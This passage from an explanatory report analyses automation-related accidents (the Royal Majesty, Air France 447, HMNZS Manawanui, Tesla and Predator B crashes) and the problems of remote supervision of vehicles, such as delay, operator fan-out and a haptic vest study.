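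The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a stored track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable from the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one, the compass heading and the measured speed. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as if they were satellite positions, while the wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west-southwest.

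The officers believed they were on course because their displays showed the ship on course. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second, then showing the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen for the rest of the voyage. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them, although they read coordinates from that screen every hour to plot on a paper chart. The plotting could not reveal errors in the autopilot's position, because both used the same coordinates.

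The officers also relied on an alarm designed to sound if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own estimate by more than 200 metres. The autopilot made its estimate by dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed log. Once the receiver did likewise, both calculations came to

estimated position = last fix + distance run along the compass heading.

Neither calculation included the ship's sideways drift, so the two estimates stayed close to each other while the ship moved away from both. At the average rate of drift, an independent position as accurate as a satellite fix would have differed from them by 200 metres within about 13 minutes.

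The error went undetected partly because two manufacturers had made different assumptions. Raytheon, which made the receiver, programmed it to mark its data as invalid during dead reckoning and assumed that any connected device would check the mark, but the autopilot, made by STN Atlas, did not. STN Atlas told investigators that it knew a land-based radio system, Loran-C, would back up the GPS, but that nobody had mentioned dead reckoning. Nobody had used the receiver's connection for an external alarm either.

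Several other cues, including Loran-C, could have alerted the officers to the error. Loran-C showed the right position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 5 pm and 6 pm on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. If the drift was steady, the difference should have been more than 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

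At about 6:45 pm, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck some 17 miles to the west, but glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The second officer, who took over at 8 pm, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When lookouts reported red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket Island, and later blue and white water ahead, the second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. His radar would have shown the island at a range of 12 miles, but it was set to 6. Somebody had also left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting. At the usual 3 metres, it might have sounded 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

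The ship hit a shoal at 10:25 pm, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought they were. The NTSB writes that the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, though its clock times give about 33 and a half. The average drift was therefore only half a knot. At the ship's speed of about 14 knots, that is a difference in direction of about two degrees. No one was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

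The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training by the cruise line, the design of the bridge equipment and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. It also suggested that, after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers believed they no longer needed a second source of position. Their trust in GPS was understandable, but if comparing two sets of coordinates takes half a minute, hourly checks would have taken only about 17 minutes over the whole voyage.

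### Air France 447, 2009

Air France 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. In the early hours of 1 June 2009, it was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with the autopilot flying and the automatic throttle controlling the engines. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier, and the two co-pilots had just turned the aircraft slightly, probably to avoid bad weather shown on the radar.

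At 2:10:05, the aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings, probably because ice crystals had blocked its pitot probes, which measure speed from the pressure of the oncoming air. According to Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, the flight computers then rejected the inconsistent data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switched to a control mode with fewer protections against unsafe manoeuvres, as they were designed to do. The co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in turbulence without knowing their speed.

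The co-pilots could tell that the autopilot had disconnected, but DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) quotes the chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, as saying that they never understood they were in a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and a pilot normally has to lower the nose to recover. It is harder to establish what the co-pilots believed instead, because flight recorders preserve words and control movements but not thoughts. Investigators did not have the recorder evidence until May 2011, nearly two years after the crash.

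The loss of airspeed readings should have prompted the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither co-pilot called for it. The stall warning sounded later, but the French investigation authority, the BEA, found that the crew did not recognise the approaching stall, did not react immediately and never diagnosed the stall itself.

The aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It had already stalled when the captain returned to the cockpit, about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

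BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes a chain of causes that began with inconsistent speed readings. The pilot flying made inappropriate control inputs, and neither co-pilot connected the lost readings with the right procedure. The other co-pilot noticed the change in flight path late, and the pilot flying did not correct it enough. The magazine *Flying* quotes the BEA's finding that the technical problems left the pilots "completely surprised". They had also not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there.

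Flight Safety Foundation reported that Jean-Paul Troadec, the BEA's director, attributed the accident above all to "the crew losing situation awareness". Airlines can do less with this summary than with the BEA's chain of causes.

### Manawanui, 2024

On 5 October 2024, the Royal New Zealand Navy survey ship HMNZS Manawanui was mapping uncharted water beside a reef off Samoa, ahead of a meeting of Commonwealth leaders. Two azimuth thrusters, which swivel beneath the hull, propelled and steered the ship.

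The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* inferred the ship's steering mode from recorded thruster movements. On autopilot, the port thruster stays in line with the hull while the starboard one steers. By the court's timeline, the ship changed between manual steering and autopilot four times in nine minutes. The last change, at about 18:13:08, put it on autopilot on a heading of 340 degrees, towards the reef.

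At 18:14:47, the officer of the watch on HMNZS Manawanui moved the thruster controls to turn right, but the ship kept its heading. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the navy chief says the crew thought control of the thrusters had failed and did not realise that the autopilot was still on. The court found no evidence of a steering or power failure.

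The officer then ordered full power astern. The power increased, but the thrusters kept pushing the ship ahead, so it sped up from about 6 knots to nearly 11. This would have made the mistaken diagnosis more convincing, because a ship that speeds up forwards seems to have a serious fault if you think you are reversing it.

The ship's failure to turn was a cue, and so was the mismatch between the thruster angles he ordered and the actual ones. He did not need to interpret either correctly, because the navy's first step for a thruster failure is to take the ship out of autopilot. That would have restored the steering even though the thrusters had not failed.

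The ship first struck the reef at 18:17:59, 3 minutes and 12 seconds after it failed to turn. The crew took another 9 minutes and 41 seconds to disengage the autopilot. By then, the commanding officer and several others had come to the bridge. Their arrival did not lead to a quick correction, perhaps because the officer of the watch told the commanding officer as she arrived that he had full power astern and the ship was not stopping. He passed on his misunderstanding of the situation along with the facts. Soon after the crew regained control, the voice recorder recorded someone saying, "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

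The ship later caught fire, capsized and sank, but all 75 people on board had abandoned it safely. The court found that the direct cause was a series of human errors in which the crew put the ship on a heading towards land and left the autopilot on when they tried to turn. It also named 12 contributing factors, including training, planning, risk management, supervision, haste and distraction. The supervisor on the bridge had not completed all the thruster courses, and neither he nor the commanding officer held the required endorsement for the ship. The officer of the watch did hold it, so the missing endorsements can explain only part of what happened.

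The mission made the mistake far more dangerous. In open water, a few minutes on the wrong heading would only have delayed and embarrassed the crew, but the survey had taken the ship to within about half a nautical mile of a reef. A ship covers that distance in five minutes at 6 knots, and the acceleration shortened that time. The crew had no navigation plan for the survey loaded in the electronic chart system.

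### Cars whose drivers must supervise

Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Tesla's partial automation systems, and the driver has to supervise both. They are different products, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

In October 2025, two Tesla drivers died on American freeways after their cars stopped in live lanes and other vehicles hit them. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports to the US regulator. A year later, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends compares it with a 2024 crash in Fullerton, California, in which a Tesla hit a police car at the scene of an earlier accident. The table separates the drivers' accounts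 from other evidence.

| Crash | What the driver said | What other evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 6 October 2025 | Nothing; the driver died | Tesla's report verifies that driver assistance was on and the car was at 0 mph |
| Arizona, 31 October 2025 | Nothing; the driver died | The same |
| Fullerton, June 2024 | "Self-drive" mode was on while he used his phone | Police did not confirm that any system was on |
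| Fairfield, 13 October 2026 | Reportedly, that he was asleep with FSD on | Dashcam video shows the car entering the closed lanes; investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on at impact |

The evidence that driver assistance was on is therefore better for the two fatal crashes than for Fairfield, but nobody outside the investigations can say why the cars stopped. Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and the field for the system's operating area, calling them confidential business information. The software might have reacted to an obstacle that was not there, or stopped because the driver was not responding. A mechanical fault or an action by the driver is also possible. The public record does not rule out any of these explanations, which would require quite different remedies. It also does not show what the drivers believed, what warnings they received or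 how long they had to act.

The Fairfield driver's reported admission that he was asleep is probably credible, since it hardly helps him. If he was asleep, he may know that he switched FSD on, but not whether it was still on at impact. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was on, and perhaps also whether the software detected the cones, flares and emergency lights and whether the driver monitoring detected that he was asleep. Until investigators release that data, the crash does not establish that FSD failed. US regulators are separately investigating whether Tesla's software detects poor visibility, but nobody has shown that visibility played a part in this crash.

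Proving that FSD was on would not show what would have happened without it. A driver who falls asleep in an ordinary car may leave the road within seconds. Driver assistance could prevent that crash, but the car could still crash several miles later. The system could also have made him more willing to drive while tired. To judge the overall effect, researchers would need to know how often drivers fall asleep with and without the system, and how often each group crashes.

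A crash in Texas shows why investigators should be slow to blame automation. A Tesla Model 3 hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. Anyone who knew only that Autopilot had been in use might have blamed it for the crash.

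The finding does not explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have meant to speed up, mistaken the pedal for the brake or misunderstood what the car was doing. If he misunderstood, Autopilot could have contributed to the crash without causing the acceleration. Courts can divide responsibility in such cases. In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot.

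### Operators who hold a vessel in position

Accidents are a poor guide to how people usually keep control of automated systems, so it also helps to study normal work. In *High reliability management and control operator risks in autonomous marine systems*, Utne, Schjølberg and Roe examine crews who use dynamic positioning and operators of remotely controlled underwater robots. They apply a framework first developed to study operators of complex infrastructure in real time.

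The risks differ between operational states, so operators have to track which state the vessel is in as well as whether it is in the right place.

For example, suppose a supply ship holds position beside an oil platform with four equal thrusters, each running at 60% of its maximum. If one fails, the other three can take over its share by running at 80%, since 4 × 60 / 3 = 80. Now suppose the wind rises until each thruster has to run at 80%. The ship has not moved and nothing has broken, but if one thruster failed, the other three would need to run at 107%, so they could no longer hold the ship away from the platform.

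The ship's position alone would not distinguish these two states, but an operator who watches the spare thrust could stop the work and move the ship away while all four thrusters still run. Managing risk in real time means acting on a shrinking margin like this, before any alarm requires it. It also gives the operator a better idea of the conditions the computer is handling if she has to take over. The officers on the Royal Majesty had no such task, because their hourly plotting did not show how well the GPS was working.

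Utne and colleagues conclude that designers of future autonomous ships should support reliable control by operators and continuous risk management. This advice is sensible, but an analysis of two kinds of operation is not enough to estimate how many accidents following it would prevent.

### Comparing the cases

The three best-documented accidents had different causes, although each crew misunderstood what its vessel or aircraft was doing.

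| Case | First sign of the problem | Time to impact | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | A second of chirps, then letters on a small screen | About 33½ hours | Undetected sensor failure |
| Air France 447 | The autopilot disconnected | 4 min 23 s | Sudden takeover |
| Manawanui | The ship did not turn | 3 min 12 s | Mode confusion |

Manawanui is the clearest case of mode confusion, because the equipment worked and the crew were wrong only about whether the autopilot was steering. There was some mode confusion on the Royal Majesty too, where the officers believed the receiver was using satellites when it had switched to dead reckoning after a connection broke. However, they were right that the autopilot was steering. Sensors also failed on Air France 447, but the computers detected the problem and immediately handed control to the co-pilots.

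A loud alarm would probably have saved the Royal Majesty, whose officers had more than a day to check their position. It would have helped the crew of Air France 447 much less, because they already had a stall warning and did not act on it. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously therefore addresses only part of the problem. The autopilot on Air France 447 did fail obviously, but the crew still had to understand the situation and fly the aircraft.

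The car crashes do not yet fit this comparison. If the Fairfield driver's account is accurate, he was not supervising at all, which is different from misunderstanding a mode or struggling with a sudden takeover. The cases in which cars stopped in Florida and Arizona could involve any of these problems or none of them.

### Hindsight and selection

The second officer of the Royal Majesty met each important cue separately, among many ordinary sights and reports, so the cues were harder to recognize then than they are in hindsight. One cue came when fishing boats radioed a cruise ship at a position near the Royal Majesty's true one. The NTSB thought it reasonable that he did not respond, because the calls were not urgent and the position was far from where he believed he was.

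A fair test of an action is whether it was a mistake given what the person knew at the time, without hindsight. By that test, the officer was wrong to report a buoy he had not seen, whether or not the ship later ran aground. The failure to compare the GPS with Loran-C was also a mistake, because using two sources of position was already standard practice.

The Manawanui court tried to avoid another common error, settling on one root cause. It decided that looking for one would hinder its analysis of how multiple factors interacted. It instead looked for contributing factors, which it defined as things that made the accident more likely, but a single accident cannot establish that by itself. The ship had reported 20 personnel deficiencies against a crew of 45. Those gaps may have mattered little if most navy ships sail with similar ones and return safely, but they deserve more suspicion if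 such gaps are rare. Investigators need records of uneventful voyages to tell which is true.

Accident reports also leave out the cases in which crews recovered. If automation surprised crews 1,000 times and they recovered 990 times, the ten accident reports would all describe crews who missed cues, even though crews caught 99% of the problems. Accidents can show that a failure is possible and how it unfolds, but not how often it happens or whether the vessel would have been safer without automation.

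To estimate that, researchers have to include the times when people recovered. The BEA did some of this when it studied other cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews faced much the same fault as Air France 447, so their responses can help show what worked and how unusual the Air France crew's response was.

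## What changes when the operators are not on board?

People who supervise an uncrewed platform can lose situation awareness just as a crew can, and distance adds further problems. Lookouts on the Royal Majesty saw blue and white water ahead while the bridge displays showed the ship safely on course. An operator ashore would have had only the displays and perhaps a camera pointed at the water ahead.

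### What an operator ashore cannot sense

Suppose the harbour ferry sails without its skipper, who now supervises it from an office. On board, she could feel a thruster start to vibrate, hear a shout from the water or smell hot insulation before any alarm sounded. She noticed these things without looking for them. In the office, she learns of them only if a designer has fitted the right sensor and found a way to present its signal, so she may miss problems the designer did not expect.

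She also sees less than she would on deck, where she could turn her head and would notice movement at the edge of her view. For a given number of pixels, a wider camera view shows less detail. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 60 degrees, each degree gets 32 pixels, and a swimmer's head 25 centimetres across is about two pixels wide at 200 metres. If the picture covers 120 degrees, the head is about one pixel wide, and nobody could recognise it as a person. More cameras can cover the wider view without losing detail, but they give her more pictures to watch.

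A remote pilot loses some sensations that can mislead pilots on board. The inner ear's balance organs cannot distinguish a long, steady turn from level flight, which is one reason pilots in cloud lose track of which way is up.

It is harder to say how being out of danger affects an operator. A skipper who could drown with her passengers has a strong reason to keep checking the thrusters, and a remote operator may take risks that the skipper would not. But fear can narrow attention, so a remote operator may think more clearly about a fire on board. Remote operators still have passengers to protect and jobs to lose, so the difference may be small.

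### Delay

A remote driver sees where the vehicle was a moment ago, and her command reaches it a moment later still. Before the vehicle begins to respond, it travels

distance = speed × (delay to the operator + her reaction time + delay back).

Suppose a remotely operated car is moving at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, and the signal takes a quarter of a second each way. If the operator needs one second to react, the car travels 20.1 metres before it starts to brake. With a driver in the car who has the same reaction time, it would travel 13.4 metres, so the signal delay adds 6.7 metres, more than the length of the car. The delay adds 2.2 metres at 10 miles per hour and 45 centimetres at 2 miles per hour.

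Delay also makes steering harder. An operator who turns the wheel and sees no response for half a second may turn it further and oversteer.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about the people who remotely assist their driverless vehicles. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, contains their answers. May Mobility reported a usual one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds between vehicle and operator, and a worst case of 500. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff overseas. At Motional, signals took 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and 80 to return. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case.

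The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance, in which the operator only advises the vehicle. An extra tenth of a second is probably unimportant for assistance, although Markey's office treats Waymo's longer overseas delay as a safety problem. An assistant needs several seconds to understand the scene, and the vehicle has to deal alone with any hazard that leaves less time than that. The time a vehicle waits for someone to answer matters much more than the extra delay.

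### When the link fails

A car that loses contact with its operators can usually stop. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026), senior vice president of the driverless truck company Aurora, told Senator Markey that a truck whose request for help goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's office points out that this assumes the vehicle can find its own way to a safe place, although it may have asked for help because it could not tell how to proceed.

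Unlike a car, an aircraft cannot pull over. The Predator B, a large uncrewed aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection flies along the Mexican border, had a "lost-link profile", a looping route that it flew by itself when it lost the link to its operators. It could not land without the link, so if contact never returned, it would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route.

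The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) criticises a contractor for designing these routes without a standard method for making them safe and with too little thought for the towns and property underneath. The routes were so complicated that pilots did not know where the aircraft would go first. One pilot entered the lost-link altitude at take-off, as the procedure required, but left it unchanged when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. If the link had failed there, the aircraft could have descended out of its protected airspace to an altitude where it was less likely to regain contact.

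The pilot mistakenly left a setting from one phase of the mission in place during another. Nothing drew attention to the mistake, because the setting had no effect while the link worked.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales

An officer taking over the watch on a ship can stand beside the previous officer for ten minutes and look at the same sea. Control of a remote vehicle can pass instantly to a person who has not been following it, or to a console whose controls are set for another job. Controls set for another job caused the loss of a Predator B in Arizona on 25 April 2006.

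The aircraft had a wingspan of 66 feet and a maximum weight of 10,000 pounds. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the second. Each console had a condition lever, whose function depended on whether that console was being used to fly the aircraft.

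| Position of the lever | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open, engine runs | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. That was a sensible setting for a camera, but it would stop the engine if control of the aircraft was switched to that console. The pilot was therefore supposed to follow a checklist that included matching the levers on the two consoles before transferring control.

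That night the first console froze, and the pilot switched to the second without consulting the checklist. The lever there was in the middle position, so the console sent a command to close the aircraft's fuel valve, and the engine stopped.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display did not normally show engine data, because a camera operator does not need it. Another screen showed engine faults, but they appeared among several other highlighted warnings in no order of urgency, and the station used the same tone for every kind of fault. The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen too.

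Without its engine, the aircraft ran on battery power and shut down some equipment to save electricity, including its satellite link and the transponder that identified it to air traffic control. The pilot thought he had a communications problem and sent the aircraft onto its lost-link profile, which was perhaps the best choice given what he believed. But without engine power the aircraft could not hold its altitude, and it soon sank below the line of sight of the ground station's radio. Its software could not restart the engine by itself. The aircraft glided out of its restricted airspace, invisible to controllers, and crashed within 100 yards of a house without hurting anyone.

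According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. A crew had done so in July 2004, when switching operating positions cut the fuel to a very similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard.

The official cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of his flight instructor, since he was approved to fly only with the instructor present. He had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours but the Predator B for only 27, and the older model's console had no condition lever. When his console froze, he used a mobile phone to call the instructor, who was in a building across the ramp.

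The organisation had plenty of warning. The station's log recorded nine console freezes in three months, two of them earlier the same day. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* adds that the flight took off late because the first console could not establish a link with the aircraft. Staff had swapped the main processor boards between the two consoles to clear the last fault before take-off, and the swap may have moved the problem to the backup. They treated the freezes as routine and restarted the equipment each time.

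Aircraft with a pilot on board have no close counterpart to this failure. In a cockpit, the lever that controls an engine's fuel normally does the same job whoever is flying, and changing pilots does not move it. A pilot on board would also have heard and felt the engine stop, while the pilot at Nogales had to infer it from the aircraft's falling altitude.

The failure was possible because the pilot was not on board, but the designers could have prevented it. After the crash, engineers proposed blocking the transfer unless the levers on the two consoles were in matching positions. Better alarms would also have made up for much of what the pilot could not hear.

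Customs and Border Protection had another accident that November, on an experimental flight. A console froze, and the pilot ordered the aircraft back to its airport. During the landing, a fault in the camera interface changed his view, and he steered off the side of the runway. A pilot looking through a windscreen would have noticed any change in the view and could still have seen the rest of the runway.

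### Steering a car and advising it

Companies differ in whether their remote staff may drive a vehicle or only advise it. Aurora and May Mobility told Markey that their staff cannot drive the vehicles. Tesla said its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's policy is very close to Aurora's and May Mobility's. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". However, a response team in the United States that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car. According to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, a trained employee can move a blocked car forward at no more than 2 miles per hour, with fixed steering angles. Waymo said it had never used this tool outside training.

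Remote assistance largely avoids the problem of delay, because the software still steers and brakes, but it does not prevent mistakes. The companies all assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because a Waymo car passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating the case.

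Autonomous vehicles are least able to catch a remote operator's mistakes when they most depend on the operator's help. If an operator suggests a path through a parked lorry, a car can easily reject it because its sensors detect the lorry. The check is weaker when a vehicle requests help because it cannot interpret what it detects. For example, if a ferry's software cannot tell whether a warm spot is a swimmer and the operator wrongly says it is not, the software has little reason to overrule her.

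About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office argues that they may not know American traffic rules. Someone who learned to drive elsewhere might not know about the duty to stop for a school bus, for example, but the report does not specify where that assistant worked or which licence they held. Waymo could address most of this concern by testing its assistants on the rules they have to apply, wherever they live.

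### Tesla's collisions under remote control

By September 2026, Tesla had told the US road-safety regulator about five collisions in which a remote operator had taken control of a robotaxi. The table draws on UA.News, which relies on the news site Electrek's reading of the regulator's data, and adds details of the Houston collision from Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

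| Date and place | What happened under remote control | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move; the operator turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The operator took over to help with navigation and hit a construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road; the operator drove onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump | 2 mph |
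| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV; the operator hit the SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The operator drove between a utility pole and a dumpster and hit the dumpster | 1 mph |

Both August reports list only property damage, and neither car had passengers. All five objects were stationary, so the operators did not need to react quickly to a moving hazard. At 1 mile per hour, a half-second link delay adds only 22 centimetres of travel, but that could be enough to cause a scrape in a narrow alley. The operators may also have misjudged the gap on their screens or been unable to see the corner of the car, and the reported descriptions do not establish which of these was the cause.

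Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour for remote driving probably kept the damage small, but a car moving at that speed can still injure a pedestrian whom the cameras miss.

The five make up 14% of the 36 robotaxi incident reports Tesla had filed. Remote operators take over where the software has already got stuck, and those places are harder to drive than an average street. So although 14% seems a lot if they drive only a tiny part of the total distance, a fair comparison would be with how often an employee sitting in the same stuck car would have hit something.

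### Why nobody outside the companies can calculate a rate

Tesla has not published the number of remote interventions, so the collision rate cannot be calculated from public information. Five collisions in 50 interventions would be a rate of 10%, and Tesla ought to stop the practice. If there were 5,000 interventions, the rate would be 0.1%, and intervening remotely might be safer than leaving cars in the road until someone could reach them.

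All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. May Mobility argued that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead people. The argument has some merit, because one session might be a single click to confirm that a traffic light is off, while another might last ten minutes and involve moving a car out of an alley. But the companies could make the figures easier to compare by publishing counts for each type of session, along with the miles driven.

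Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drive more than 4 million miles a week. These figures put only a loose upper limit on how often the assistants help. Seventy people on duty all week provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 working hours. If each session took half a minute and they never paused, they could handle 1.4 million sessions, or about one for every 2.8 miles. The true rate is presumably far lower, but it could be one session in 10 miles or one in 1,000.

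Regulators need to know how often Waymo's remote assistants help its cars so they can judge what will happen if the fleet grows faster than the staff, or if many cars need help at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. A passenger deciding whether to take a taxi doesn't need this figure, because Waymo's low crash rate already includes the assistants' effect, good or bad.

### Can an operator feel what she cannot see?

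Designers can try to replace some of the sensory information that operators lose when they are not on board. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a vest that vibrates to show where a hazard is coming from. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated driverless car and a simulated drone. They used screens alone, the vest alone, and both together, with three trials for each combination of vehicle and display.

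In each trial, the vehicle moved by itself for about ten seconds. A tone then sounded, and up to three other vehicles, the hazards, closed in at 15 metres per second. Participants pressed a key when they felt ready and reported how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order. Hazards could approach the car from eight positions on the ground, and the drone from 14 positions at three heights. The position of a vibration on the back of the vest gave the hazard's direction, and in the drone trials a vibration on the front showed that it was above or below.

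After each trial, participants rated their own situation awareness and workload. The awareness score combines three sets of ratings:

awareness = understanding + supply − demand.

"Supply" is how much attention the person had available, and "demand" is how unstable, complex and changeable the situation seemed. The table gives the average scores.

| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
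|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Participants reported lower awareness and a higher workload with the drone than with the car. Both displays that used the vest produced significantly higher awareness scores than the screens alone. The type of display had no significant effect on workload. The vest seemed to help more with the drone, but that difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough to keep operators aware of hazards.

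That conclusion is too strong, partly because a lower rating for demand raises the awareness score, and a person who knows less about a situation may find it simpler. With the screens off, participants had only a few short vibrations to interpret. For both the car and the drone, lower demand ratings account for more than half of the vest's advantage over the screens. Understanding improved significantly only when participants had the screens and the vest together.

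The study also analysed how aware people felt, but not how accurately they reported the hazards. With SAGAT, researchers pause a task to ask factual questions, which can identify people who are confident but wrong. Wang and colleagues considered it impractical for such short trials, but the participants' spoken reports could have served a similar purpose.

The simulator had the location of every hazard, so the vest never missed one. On a real vehicle, the vest would depend on the same detection software that the operator is there to check. If the software failed to detect a swimmer, the vest would stay still, and an operator who had come to rely on it might be looking at the screens less.

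The drone's cameras may explain some of its lower scores. They faced forwards, backwards, up and down, but not to the sides. If each covered 120 degrees, as the car's cameras did, the front and rear views left a gap of 60 degrees on either side. Another drone approaching from the side at the same height would have been invisible on the screens but easy to feel through the vest. The vest would then have been useful for making up for a missing camera rather than for improving on a complete view.

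The study also cannot show that aircraft are generally harder to monitor than cars, because the drone task had more hazard positions and a more complicated vibration code. The trials were short and a tone announced every hazard, so they reveal little about operators who have been watching for two hours without incident. The vest looks promising as an addition to screens, particularly for directions that the cameras cover poorly.

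### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Companies save money on remote operation mainly when one person looks after several vehicles. Suppose the former skipper now supervises several identical ferries. Each can run for 60 seconds before it needs her, and she takes 15 seconds to deal with it. Each ferry therefore takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or one fifth of her time, so five would keep her fully occupied.

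Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the 60 seconds neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. They call the 15 seconds interaction effort, and later work calls it interaction time (IT). The number of vehicles one person can handle is then

N = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

With these figures, N = 60/15 + 1 = 5. She can help four other ferries (60/15) before the first one needs her again, and the added 1 counts that first ferry.

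Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this is too optimistic, because a vehicle in trouble often has to wait. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, or she may not have noticed that this one needs her. They add this wait time (WT) to the interaction time:

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each ferry waits an average of 15 seconds for the operator's attention, partly because she has lost track of it, the number she can supervise is N = 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3. That is two fewer than before, although the ferries are just as capable and she works just as fast once she starts.

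The two kinds of waiting have different effects, although the formula adds them together. If the operator has not noticed a problem and is doing nothing, the 15 seconds are lost from her working time, and the formula follows directly. If a ferry waits because she is helping another one, she is still working at full speed. She could keep up with five ferries, but each would spend part of its time below the acceptable standard. Including the second kind of wait makes the estimate more cautious, which is reasonable where waiting is dangerous.

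Both formulas assume identical vehicles that do not affect one another and an operator who solves one problem at a time. They also use averages, as if requests arrived evenly. If five ferries each need help a fifth of the time, at random moments, two or more need it at once about 26% of the time. With three ferries, the figure is 10%.

With five ferries, the operator would never rest. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Without any waiting, four ferries would keep her busy 80% of the time and three 60%, so three would be a sensible limit even if she never lost track of anything.

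An operator with a mixed fleet can add up the share of her time that each vehicle needs. Suppose a boat on a night search needs 40%. She could also handle three ordinary ferries, at 20% each, which would fill the rest of her time. Olsen and Goodrich found that neglect time falls as a task becomes more complex, for example when a robot meets more obstacles. If fog halved the ferries' neglect time to 30 seconds, the simple formula would give her a limit of three ferries (30/15 + 1) instead of five. The company might therefore need more operators as soon as the weather changed.

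Neglect time is also hard to measure. An operator who distrusts a robot will step in before it needs her, which makes it look less capable. A designer can lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower, so a higher capacity does not always mean more work gets done. Supervising more robots also tends to lengthen each interaction, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

### How much time do operators lose?

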